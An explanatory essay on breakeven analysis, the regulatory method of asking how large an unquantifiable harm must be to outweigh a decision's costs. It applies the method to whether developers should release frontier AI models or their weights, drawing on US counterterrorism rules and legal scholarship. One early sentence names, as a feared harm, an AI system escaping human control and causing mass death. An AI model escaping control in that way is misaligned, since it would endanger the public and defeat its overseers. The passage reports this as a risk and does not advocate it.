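# Breakeven analysis and the release of frontier AI models when catastrophic harm cannot be quantified

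## The release decision and the tools of regulatory analysis

Breakeven analysis is a way to judge a decision when one of the numbers it depends on cannot be estimated. The analyst calculates how large that number would have to be for the decision's benefits to equal its costs, then considers whether the true value is probably higher or lower. The US Department of Homeland Security has used the method for many of its counterterrorism rules because it can estimate what a security rule will cost but not how many attacks the rule will prevent.

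A similar gap opens whenever a company has to decide whether to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The benefits are fairly visible. Customers pay for the model, programmers finish work sooner, and scientists get results earlier, and much of this has a price or something close to one. The harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic or an AI system escaping human control and causing mass death, have not yet happened, so there is no record for estimating how often they occur.

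### What a developer can choose

In a release decision, a developer chooses whether to release a model generally, restrict it to some users, delay it or withhold it. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places these choices on a spectrum from use inside the company, through hosted access, to public release of the weights, data and code.

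| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo later |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff | Almost everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Restricted access | Chosen customers or researchers | Their access, at any time |
| Delay | Nobody outside, for now | The delay, but not the lost time |
| General release, hosted | Anyone with an account | The service, but not what users have already taken from it |
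| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

Releasing open weights is the one release choice that a developer cannot reverse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how a company that hosts a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down. The company loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The paper opposes open weights for the most capable models, but it also lists many benefits of openness, including private use on local machines, versions for neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a handful of companies.

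Switching a model off works well against harms that build up, such as fraud, because the first cases give warning of the rest. It helps against a single catastrophe only if warning signs come first, because closing an account does not delete instructions the user has already copied.

Staged release is an attempt to get that warning. The developer widens access in steps, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the practice because developers and defenders can watch the uptake at each one. How long the steps last varies enormously. By the dates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of what holding back weights achieves, OpenAI published the largest version of its early language model GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came with their weights on the day of announcement.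 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 at once in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Eleven days is probably enough to catch an obvious fault and too short to learn how people will misuse a model. (Moonshot recommended at least 64 AI chips to run it, so for most individuals the download was of little use anyway.)

A developer that delays release keeps its other options, including publishing the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. This is a reason to wait whenever useful evidence is on its way, but it does not show how long to wait. That depends on how large the benefits of waiting are compared with the harms of delay.

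### What a regulatory impact analysis contains

Governments have faced similar choices for decades, and the United States has a written procedure for them. Before adopting a rule, an agency may have to prepare a regulatory impact analysis, which studies the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires one for any rule expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews agencies' rules, explains in *Regulatory Impact Analysis Frequently Asked Questions* (2011) that benefits, costs or transfers (payments that move money from one group to another) can each meet that threshold alone. A rule that would materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs or public safety also needs an analysis, even if its economic effect is smaller.

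Another OMB document, Circular A-4, explains how to do regulatory analysis. The version in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but the Trump administration withdrew the replacement in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025).

According to an appendix to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), OMB expects an agency to explain why a rule is necessary, consider other ways to achieve the same goal, and evaluate the benefits and costs of the rule and its main alternatives, describing in words any it cannot quantify. To show that the rule is necessary, the agency should identify a market failure or some other compelling public need, and ask whether state law, insurance, voluntary programmes or the threat of lawsuits would do as well. It should also measure every effect against a baseline, usually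 the world without the rule. For a rule on frontier models, the market failure is clear, because a pandemic would kill people who never bought or used the model, and the model's price does not reflect the danger to them.

OMB then ranks three methods by how much the agency is able to measure.

Cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses from a decision, expressed in money as far as possible, to produce a single net figure. An agency that can count the benefits but cannot price them falls back on cost-effectiveness analysis, which gives the cost of each unit of a result, such as dollars per ton of pollution removed or per injury avoided. This can show which of two rules reaches a target more cheaply, but not whether the target is worth reaching.

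Breakeven analysis, which OMB also calls threshold analysis, is for benefits or costs that an agency can neither price nor count. OMB asks how small "the value of the non-quantified benefits" could be before the rule's net benefits fall to zero, or how large the unquantified costs would need to be to have the same effect. Catastrophic harm from AI seems to belong here largely by elimination, because cost-effectiveness analysis requires a count of catastrophes prevented, which nobody has.

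The National Academies note that none of the three methods addresses who gains and who loses. This matters for AI releases because the people who profit often live in different countries from the people at risk.

### Expected value and the price of a life

Analysts use expected value to put an uncertain loss on the same scale as a certain cost. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An activity with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people has an expected toll of ten deaths a year.

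Expressing deaths in dollars requires one more number, the value of a statistical life. This is the total a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of a survey in which 100,000 people say they would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and the group would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

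The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Other departments set their own values. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. So even in the kind of analysis where it is normally used, the value of a statistical life is uncertain by a factor of about three.

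An activity with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people has the same expected toll as a mine that reliably kills ten workers every year. At $14.2 million per death, the expected loss from each is $142 million a year. The mine's owner can count the deaths, but the other activity carries a tail risk, a very small chance of a very harmful outcome, and experience can hardly correct the estimate of that chance. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be a hundred times larger, at $14.2 billion a year, but ten years without a catastrophe would still be 99.9% likely. Regulators therefore cannot tell from a clean record of that length which probability is right.

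The value of a statistical life also becomes less meaningful at this scale. Economists derive it from what individuals pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Multiplying it by the roughly 340 million people in the United States gives about $4.8 quadrillion, some 150 times what the country produces in a year and more than any population could pay. The figure can be read as a way of saying that extinction would be extremely bad, which is true, but it no longer measures what anyone would give up to avoid it.

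### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Expected value assumes that there is a probability to multiply by. Often there is not, and the reasons differ.

Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have used "risk" in a narrow sense to mean that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. Road deaths are an example. Insurers can predict how many people will die in crashes next year to within a few per cent, though nobody can predict who they will be.

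Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. For example, a large terrorist bombing has happened in an American city, and analysts can describe in detail what another would do. But the National Academies point out that such attacks are rare and vary greatly, and that attackers adapt: someone who cannot get the chemicals for a bomb may use a vehicle or a gun, or go elsewhere. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to how likely an attack is once attackers can adjust to a new rule.

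Ignorance means that no one has identified the possible outcome. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, the gases seemed safe because they were neither flammable nor toxic. No analyst of the time would have put a probability on damage to the ozone layer, because no one had thought of it, and the mechanism was not published until 1974.

Policy writers often use "deep uncertainty" for any state in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. The term covers both bombings and refrigerants, but the difference between them is important for breakeven analysis. The method doesn't need a probability, but it does need a described harm of roughly known size, because it divides the cost by the size of the harm. Analysts can describe the harm from a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen. They cannot describe harms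 that a much more capable model might cause and nobody has yet imagined, so a breakeven figure will omit these without any sign that something is missing.

### Why benefits and costs change places

The vocabulary of regulatory analysis often confuses readers who come to it from debates about AI, because an agency assesses the effects of a rule rather than those of the technology. The harms that an AI rule prevents count as benefits, and the AI benefits that it delays or blocks count as costs.

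A rule that delays a model's release to protect lives can also shorten lives by delaying medical treatments. Suppose the delay makes a new treatment come too late for 1,000 people, each of whom would have gained a year of life. Kearsley's central value for a year of life is $611,000, at a discount rate of 3%, so the delay would appear in the analysis as a cost of $611 million.

Robinson makes the general point that calling an effect a cost or a benefit doesn't change the net benefit, so long as its sign is right. The choice does change the ratio of benefits to costs. If a rule prevents $3 billion of expected harm, delays $2 billion of AI benefits and costs $100 million to run, its net benefit is $900 million either way. But the ratio is about 1.4 if the analyst counts the $2 billion as a cost, and 10 if the analyst subtracts it from the benefits. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), since withdrawn,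 warned against relying on such ratios for this reason.

*Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, a Frontier Economics study for the UK government, compared a central AI regulator with changes to the existing rules for each sector. It found that AI revenue would fall less under the sector rules. The study counts lost revenue as a cost of regulation, but this is a rough measure of what society loses. Customers would spend some of that money on other things, and revenue excludes what users gain beyond the price they pay.

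The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) put the total net present social value of the preferred option at −£351.1 million. The figure is negative because the costs that analysts could price exceeded the benefits they could price, and any prevented harm they could not price counted as zero. It is therefore more useful as a breakeven figure than as a verdict on the rules. Regulation would pay for itself if the unpriced benefits were worth more than £351.1 million.

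### A company's decision and an agency's

A company deciding whether to release its own model can count the benefits of release as benefits and the harms as costs, so the unquantified harm is a cost. OMB's breakeven question covers both unquantified benefits and unquantified costs. While an agency asks how small the unquantified benefits of its rule could be before net benefits fall to zero, a company should ask how large the unquantified costs of its release would need to be to have the same effect.

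A regulatory agency and a company also count different things. A US agency is supposed to focus on effects on the country's citizens and residents, whether or not they deal with the company, and to report effects abroad separately. It also has to publish its reasoning, take comments and defend the result in court. A company answers mainly to its owners, who can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $2 billion, but the shareholders' is at most $100 million. If the release would earn the company $500 million and give its users another $1 billion in value, the owners can expect a net gain while society can expect a net loss. A company can also be too cautious, because it has no direct reason to count the users' $1 billion and may shelve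 a model that the public would be better off having. Executives have other reasons to be careful, including that a catastrophe would affect them too.

The difference that I would expect to matter most is the baseline.

A company compares releasing its model with not releasing it, assuming its rivals carry on either way. The relevant quantity is the added risk, which is how much the release raises the probability of catastrophe. It can be small even for a dangerous model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical know-how of biological work, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports a score just 1.2 percentage points below that of OpenAI's closed frontier model. But open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably at the time. A developer in that position can argue that its release adds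 little risk.

Every developer can make the same argument in turn, so the danger can increase greatly through steps that each look negligible. An agency that binds all developers at once has a different baseline and can claim credit for preventing the whole increase, but only for developers within its reach. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, capable reasoning models passed outside the control of any single US laboratory, and American restraint caused less delay than before.

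## How breakeven analysis works and when its answer is informative

After choosing a baseline, the analyst does the breakeven calculation by setting the net benefit to zero and solving for the missing number. That number can be the value of a benefit, the probability of an event, or the share of a risk that a measure removes.

### The three formulas

Sometimes an agency can count a benefit but has no price for it. It then needs the breakeven value of the benefit:

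*breakeven value per unit = (cost − priced benefits) ÷ number of units*

Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), a law article that defends the method, discusses a Justice Department rule on wheelchair access to toilets. For one type of toilet room, the costs exceeded the benefits that the department could price by $32.6 million a year. The department expected disabled people to use the new rooms 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if they valued the added safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. Another type of room cost more to alter and served far fewer people, so its breakeven value was higher, at about $2.20 a visit.

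If the agency knows what an event would cost but not how likely it is, the unknown is the breakeven probability:

*breakeven probability = cost ÷ loss if the event happens*

Suppose a security rule costs $100 million a year and a terrorist attack would cost $20 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.005, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by half a percentage point. Agencies often invert this fraction to express it as a frequency, which here means the rule must prevent one attack every 200 years on average.

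For a release decision, the cost in the formula is the benefit lost by withholding the model. If withholding it would forgo $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the breakeven probability is one in 1,000. The developer should compare this probability with the risk added by the release, not with the total risk from AI.

One attack every 200 years is hard to judge without knowing how often attacks would happen anyway. The critical risk reduction, which is the share of the existing risk that a measure must remove to cover its cost, brings that in:

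*critical risk reduction = cost ÷ (probability without the measure × loss)*

If the yearly chance of an attack is 2%, the expected loss without the rule is $400 million a year, and the rule must remove a quarter of it to break even. At this baseline, removing a quarter of the risk is the same requirement as preventing one attack every 200 years, though it sounds like much more to expect from one rule.

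| Yearly chance of an attack without the rule | Expected loss per year | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | 5% |
| 2% | $400 million | 25% |
| 1% | $200 million | 50% |
| 0.5% | $100 million | 100% |
| 0.1% | $20 million | 500%, which is impossible |

If the annual chance of an attack is below 0.5%, the rule costs more than it saves even if it prevents every attack. But the breakeven frequency is one attack in 200 years in every row, so an agency that reports only that frequency leaves out the chance of an attack, which determines whether the rule could save enough to cover its cost.

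### Sensitivity analysis, switching values and negligence

Several other calculations look much like this one.

Sensitivity analysis starts from a best estimate. The analyst varies the inputs, usually one at a time, and sees how much the result changes. OMB's Circular A-4 recommends using it to find "switch points", such as the value of an input at which net benefits change sign. That switch point is a breakeven value, but the analyst can compare it with the best estimate to see how wrong the estimate can be before the conclusion changes. Breakeven analysis is mostly for cases with no best estimate, so someone has to judge the breakeven value without that comparison.

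British officials calculate "switching values". In the Treasury's Green Book, the government's guide to appraising policies and projects, a switching value is the value of an input at which the recommended option would change. Another option can become better before the recommended one's net benefit falls to zero. Suppose a large flood barrier has a net benefit of £50 million and a small one has a net benefit of £30 million. If the large barrier runs more than £20 million over budget, the small one becomes the better choice, although the large one would still be better than nothing until the overrun reached £50 million. A frontier developer also has more than two options, so delay may become better than general release at a much lower added risk than the level at which release does net harm.

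The negligence formula in American tort law is even closer to breakeven analysis. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner has a duty to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Dividing both sides by the loss shows that the duty applies when the probability of the accident exceeds the breakeven probability, which is the burden divided by the loss. A court has to reach a view on the accident's probability after it happens, while a regulator using breakeven analysis leaves the probability unspecified beforehand.

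Hand's formula can also mislead people who ignore how much of the risk the precaution removes. In the security example, the expected loss is $400 million and the rule costs $100 million, so failing to adopt it looks negligent. But if the rule removed only a tenth of the risk, it would save $40 million a year, less than half its cost.

### Sunstein's case for the method

From 2009 to 2012, Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. He argues that an agency should quantify what it can and then work out how large the remaining benefits would have to be to justify the rule's costs. Agencies already did this often, but in his view nobody had closely examined when the resulting figure was useful.

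Sunstein thinks breakeven analysis is most useful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the unknown quantity. He imagines a clean water rule that costs $200 million and has ecological benefits that nobody can price. If the rule would slightly improve 20 small, little-visited lakes, the improvement would have to be worth $10 million per lake to justify the cost, which is hard to believe. If it would greatly improve 200,000 bodies of water, some of them very large, the improvement would have to be worth only $1,000 for each, which is plausible. In both cases, the agency can probably decide without knowing what cleaner water is worth.

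A breakeven figure can settle a decision only if it lies outside the range of plausible values. In Sunstein's example of a financial rule, the breakeven figure itself varies widely. The rule would cost between $300 million and $5 billion, and the crisis it is meant to prevent would cost between $150 billion and, on the most extreme estimate, $51 trillion. If the rule's cost is at the top of its range and the crisis's cost is at the bottom, the rule must lower the probability of a crisis by one in 30 to break even. In the opposite case, a reduction of one in 170,000 is enough. Sunstein admits that one in 30 seems high for a single rule. It is also hard to see what evidence could distinguish a reduction of one in 10,000 from one of one in 100,000.

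When an agency has no bounds on the value of a benefit, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with harms that already have a dollar value. The value of a statistical life, then about $9 million, can serve as a ceiling for nonfatal injuries. The EPA had also valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000, chronic lung disease at $21,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. An agency valuing a newly discovered lung condition can at least place it somewhere on this scale.

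If comparisons fail too, the agency can still state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost, which Sunstein calls conditional justification. This identifies the missing facts and makes explicit an assumption that critics can dispute and the agency can check later, but it does not determine what the agency should do.

His main test case is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. Reversing vehicles killed an average of 210 people a year in the United States and injured 15,000, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and 31% of the dead were children under five. The department expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, or perhaps as much as $924 million. It estimated the benefits at $265 million to $396 million, with a high estimate of $595 million. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded the benefits by at least $200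 million.

The department went ahead anyway. It cited the youth of many victims, the anguish of parents who run over their own child, the greater danger to old and disabled people, and easier parking. But it did not work out what these would have to be worth.

Sunstein tries to fill the gap. He supposes that easier driving is worth at least $30 per car, which would add $180 million if the rule put cameras in six million cars that would otherwise lack them. (His working paper has 60,000 cars, which would add only $1.8 million.) He also cites research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, which would add another $45 million. Together these would cover the $200 million.

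The unpriced benefits must therefore be worth about $33 per car. This figure sounds modest and is much easier to debate than $200 million, but Sunstein notes that a camera would cost about $45 for many cars and that many buyers did not seem willing to pay it. He suggests that they may value cameras more once they have used them, which is plausible. Still, the $30 is an assumption, and most of the result depends on it. At $15 per car, the extra benefits would total $135 million and the rule would not break even. In any case, Congress had already removed much of the choice by passing a child safety law that directed NHTSA, the road safety agency that wrote the rule, to change the standard.

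Sunstein accepts that this work will leave some decisions unresolved. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser between choosing for reasons and picking without them, as when a shopper takes one of several identical tins. An agency that picks has to explain why, because US courts normally treat arbitrary decisions as unlawful. Sunstein hopes such cases are extremely rare but concedes that picking may sometimes be the best a regulator can do.

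He also allows for what Ullmann-Margalit called opting, which is making a decision that will transform one's own values. Releasing a very powerful AI system could be such a decision for a whole society, and then it would be unclear whose values should determine how much the benefits are worth.

### Farber's objections

*Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) is a reply to Sunstein. Daniel Farber, who teaches environmental law at Berkeley, agrees that breakeven analysis can help, especially when an agency has reliable bounds, but he objects to how much weight Sunstein gives it. OMB presents the method as one aid among several, but Farber reads Sunstein as making it the controlling test in nearly every case where uncertainty prevents full quantification.

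He doubts that the bounds will be reliable. An agency uses breakeven analysis because it cannot estimate a risk, so it may be optimistic to expect it to know how high or low the risk could be. Sunstein has a partial answer, because a bound can rest on different knowledge from an estimate. For example, an agency may have no idea how much drivers will like a camera but know quite well how many cars are sold.

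This answer is much weaker for the probability of a rare event, because a short record without a catastrophe is compatible with very different risks. Ruling out yearly probabilities above one in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, even if the risk stayed constant. So I think Farber is right that a company or regulator worried about catastrophic harm from AI can't get a useful bound from the record.

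Psychology can also lead an agency to leave the worst outcomes out of the range it considers. Farber's examples of outcomes that agencies failed to anticipate include terrorists flying jets into buildings, a massive blowout at a deep-water oil well and a tsunami that causes a nuclear meltdown. He describes how close-knit groups settle on strong views and discourage dissent, and how people look for evidence that suits them. Officials may also give too much weight to a cost today compared with a larger loss later. Those who have approved similar projects for years without an accident may start to treat a small risk as no risk, and an AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe could easily do the same.

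Sunstein can reply that biased officials will also be biased when they use some other method, or none. He acknowledges in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that officials' motives, emotions and sources of information may lead them into error. A published breakeven figure at least gives outsiders something to challenge. But the calculation doesn't prompt anyone to look for worse outcomes, and Farber prefers methods that do, such as planning for several contrasting scenarios.

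Farber also warns against asking whether the harm will probably exceed the breakeven point. Suppose a rule costs $100 million and would prevent a harm that has a 90% chance of being $20 million and a 10% chance of being $2 billion. The harm is probably far below breakeven, so an agency that looked only at the most likely outcome would reject the rule. But the expected harm is $218 million, more than twice what the rule costs.

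Sunstein can answer this objection. He recommends using expected values where an agency has them, and an agency that compares the expected harm with the breakeven figure will get the right answer. But it has to include the 10% chance when it calculates the expected harm, so the problem of missing tails remains.

The comparisons with known prices are also less reliable than they look. Sunstein writes that it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter, or a modest improvement in water quality, as highly as a human life. Farber argues that the value of an otter and the value of a statistical life are too different in kind to compare. The value of a statistical life measures the extra pay that workers demand for taking small risks, while the value of an otter comes from tourism, its role in the ecosystem and what people would give up to prevent its suffering.

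Sunstein then shows that a different framing can easily reverse the intuition. Ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons of a nasty pollutant into a lake every day. If stopping one gallon is worth the price of a cigarette, about 25 cents, stopping all of it is worth $30,000 a day, or nearly $11 million a year. That is more than the $9 million he used as the value of a life.

Sunstein noticed a similar problem in the wheelchair rule. A cost of $2 per toilet visit sounds trivial, but for an employee who makes 600 visits a year it comes to $1,200. Farber returned to the problem in the Legal Planet blog post *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), which is milder and treats breakeven analysis as one possible approach. He considers a project that has benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million but would kill a thousand sea otters. The project breaks even if an otter is worth $5,000. But people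 may respond differently to spending $5 million on a thousand otters than to collecting fifty cents from each of ten million people, although the total is the same. He suggests borrowing from economists who design surveys on such questions, because they have learned which wordings produce more meaningful answers.

Sunstein could avoid most of this trouble by comparing only similar harms, such as a stroke with a heart attack. For a catastrophe caused by AI, putting a monetary value on the harm is usually a smaller problem than estimating its probability. Most of the loss would be deaths. Official values for a death differ by a factor of about three, while estimates of the probability can differ by a factor of thousands.

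Farber's last complaint about the method concerns a 2012 rule to reduce prison rape. The Justice Department estimated that sexual abuse in prisons, jails and juvenile facilities caused about $51.8 billion of harm a year. The rule would cost $468.5 million a year, so the critical risk reduction was only 0.9%. The department calculated that the rule would break even if it prevented the abuse of 1,671 people a year.

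Several commenters replied that if the standards passed so easily, the department should make them stricter. It refused, partly because it thought some states might ignore standards that cost more. Farber finds the department's reasons dubious and thinks breakeven analysis made the refusal easier, because it presented the decision as a choice between this rule and no rule. An executive order already required agencies to choose the option with the greatest net benefits.

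Sunstein repeats that requirement in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, but when he discusses the prison rule he sets aside the possibility of stricter and looser versions. An agency can account for those versions by running a separate breakeven calculation for each increase in strictness. If a tougher version of the prison rule cost another $468.5 million a year, it would have to prevent another 0.9% of the original harm, however much the first version had prevented. A developer could do the same for restricted access, a short delay and a long delay, comparing the extra benefit lost at each step with the extra risk removed.

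Farber also notes that Sunstein offers no experiments or follow-up studies showing that agencies make better decisions with breakeven analysis than without it. The criticism is fair, but Farber calls his own observations preliminary and has no such evidence for his alternatives either.

### Why not estimate anyway?

Masur and Posner (2016) make a more basic objection in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*. They think agencies should estimate the missing number, even if they have to guess, and that once they have an estimate, calculating the breakeven point is "idle".

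They argue in part that agencies give up too early. They collected all 106 major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 and found only two in which the agency had fully quantified both costs and benefits. In 56 of them, the agency put no figure on the costs, the benefits or both. Agencies blamed missing data or similar difficulties in 77 rules, and claimed in only nine that an effect was impossible to quantify in principle. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* shows that gaps still remained in fiscal year 2023. It cites an OMB report on 30 major rules from that year, excluding those that mainly transfer money, and 36.7% of the 30 did not quantify either costs or benefits.

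Sometimes the agency already had most of the information it needed for a breakeven analysis. After the BP oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department tightened the safety rules for deep-water drilling. It knew that companies had drilled 4,123 deep-water wells and that one had caused a catastrophic spill, but it did not estimate the dollar value of avoiding another. BP's costs had reached $42.2 billion by early 2013. Multiplying that by one in 4,123 gives an expected loss of about $10 million per well, so safety measures that cost $1 million per well would have to remove about a tenth of the risk to break even. A probability based on one spill is unreliable, and Masur and Posner criticise the department for ignoring how long each well had been operating. Even so, a rough estimate of the critical risk reduction would have been more informative than no estimate.

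Masur and Posner illustrate their own proposal with a hypothetical chemical that causes cancer in rats. No one has studied its effects on people, but an experienced official suspects that it is dangerous. The official might guess that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of dying from it, and that half of them will get ten headaches a year. If a statistical life is valued at $6 million and a headache at $20, these guesses imply that preventing the harm is worth $6,010,000. Masks for the workers would cost $1 million. An economist who recorded the unproven benefit as zero would reject the masks, but Masur and Posner argue that zero is more arbitrary than the official's guess.

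They would require agencies to publish such guesses, say how confident they are, and revise them as evidence arrives. White House reviewers could then check which agencies guess badly. The requirement would also make it harder for an agency to use "unquantified benefits" to hide a weak case.

Masur and Posner are right that acting implies some kind of estimate. An agency that adopts the $100 million security rule because it expects a net gain must believe, even if it doesn't say so, that the rule prevents at least one attack every 200 years. If the agency has a better estimate, it should publish it.

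The breakeven calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements affect the decision and are therefore worth trying to settle. Suppose the breakeven probability for releasing a model is one in 1,000. Two experts who put the added risk at one in 50 and one in 200 disagree by a factor of four, but both should oppose release. If they put it at one in 500 and one in 2,000, they still disagree by a factor of four, but now the decision depends on which of them is right.

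The plan to revise guesses also works much better for headaches than for catastrophes. If the official is wrong about the headaches, a survey of the workers will show it within a year. A guess about the yearly chance of a catastrophe could stay wrong for decades without anyone noticing, so the agency would need other evidence to correct it, such as near misses or tests of the safeguards.

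## Terrorism rules and the question of how much risk reduction is enough

Officials who write counterterrorism rules often have to make guesses of this kind. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, at first tried to estimate how much its rules would reduce the risk of an attack. It switched to breakeven analysis in 2005, when OMB began to look harder at the costs and benefits of security rules. Jennifer Baxter, whose consulting firm worked on the agency's analyses, explained why at a RAND workshop in November 2011.

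Past attacks were too few and too varied to project from, and attackers would adapt to any new rule. It was hard to build a new risk model in the time an agency usually has to write a rule, and each alternative version of the rule required questioning a panel of experts again. The models also often relied on classified information, which the agency could not put in the public record. Another reason Baxter gave was a general feeling that any rule that might prevent another 9/11 was worth having, whatever it cost.

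Breakeven analysis was an advance for security rules. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) found that these rules had largely escaped the cost-benefit analysis that other major rules had to undergo. Farrow and Shapiro also pointed to hidden assumptions in the Department of Homeland Security's breakeven figures and suggested how the department could move towards explicit cost-benefit analysis, which they expected to be difficult. The National Academies found that the department was still using breakeven analysis widely in 2018.

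An analyst can pick one kind of attack and calculate how often the rule must prevent it, or start from an estimate of the country's total terrorism risk and calculate the critical risk reduction. Two RAND researchers tried the second approach in 2007 on a rule about travel documents.

### A border rule and an insurer's model

At the time, US citizens could drive home from Canada or Mexico without a passport. A 2004 law required the department to check more reliably who was entering, and the proposed rule called for a passport, a new passport card or a card from a trusted-traveller programme. The agency's preferred version, which exempted children under 16, would cost about $360 million a year. That covered what travellers would pay for the documents, the value of trips some people would no longer take, and the government's equipment and inspections.

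LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, compared this cost with the country's total expected loss from terrorism. They took the expected loss from a model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe-modelling firm, had built for insurers. The model combines 37 methods of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to smallpox, with more than 3,000 targets. Twice a year, RMS asks experts how likely an attack is, and how likely an attack would be to hit a particular city or type of target or to involve a particular weapon. In the model, an attack has an 89% chance of being in one of ten cities. Physical models of blast, fire and contamination are used to estimate the deaths, injuries and damage in each scenario, which are combined with the probabilities to calculate an expected loss per year.

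Under RMS's standard view of the threat, terrorism was expected to cause 450 deaths, about 8,350 mostly minor injuries, and $1.3 billion in damage and interrupted business each year. LaTourrette and Willis valued a statistical life at $3 million or $6 million and tried several values for injuries, which put the total expected loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would therefore have to remove between 7% and 13% of all terrorism risk in the United States to cover its cost.

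They then halved and doubled the assumed risk.

| Assumed terrorism risk | Expected loss per year | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Half the standard estimate | $1.4 billion to $2.6 billion | 14% to 26% |
| Standard estimate | $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion | 7% to 13% |
| Twice the standard estimate | $5.5 billion to $10 billion | 3.5% to 6.6% |

Even a 7% reduction in risk would be hard for a document check to achieve, because the rule does nothing about attackers who already live in the country or hold valid passports. If a fifth of the total risk came from people who would otherwise cross a land border with poor documents, the rule would have to stop between a third and two-thirds of them to break even. LaTourrette and Willis did not estimate how many it would stop.

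They also chose the range from half to double for convenience, because the overall uncertainty was hard to characterise. The true risk could easily lie outside that range.

RMS built the model for companies that insure commercial property and pay compensation to injured workers, so it left out a great deal. It counted employees but not shoppers, hotel guests, airline passengers, children at school or people at home. It excluded psychological injuries, legal liability, homes, and wider economic losses such as falling sales. It also excluded the government's property and staff, although RMS put government buildings in the first of its eight groups of targets.

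All these omissions make the expected loss too small and the required risk reduction too large. Leaving out side benefits, such as less smuggling, also overstates the required reduction. But the $360 million excludes any trade lost with Canada and Mexico, which would raise the required reduction, so it could be more than 13%.

LaTourrette and Willis also warn that a measure limiting the damage from the worst attacks may barely reduce the expected loss, because those attacks are so improbable. It could fail the breakeven test and still be worth having if the damage it prevents is irreversible.

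### Fertiliser and body scanners

The Department of Homeland Security based most of its published breakeven figures on an example of an attack rather than a model of total risk. Its *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* (2011) proposed to register buyers and sellers of the fertiliser, check them against the terrorist watch list, and make sellers verify each buyer's identity, keep records for two years and report thefts within a day. The example for this rule was the truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people.

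The department put the cost of the bombing at about $1.35 billion. Roughly $1 billion of this came from valuing the 168 deaths at $6 million each, and the rest covered expenses such as replacing the building. The programme would cost about $95.5 million a year, so it would break even if it prevented one such attack every 14.1 years. Estimates of the programme's annual cost ranged from $43 million to $148 million, which would put the breakeven interval at 31 years for the lowest estimate and 9 years for the highest.

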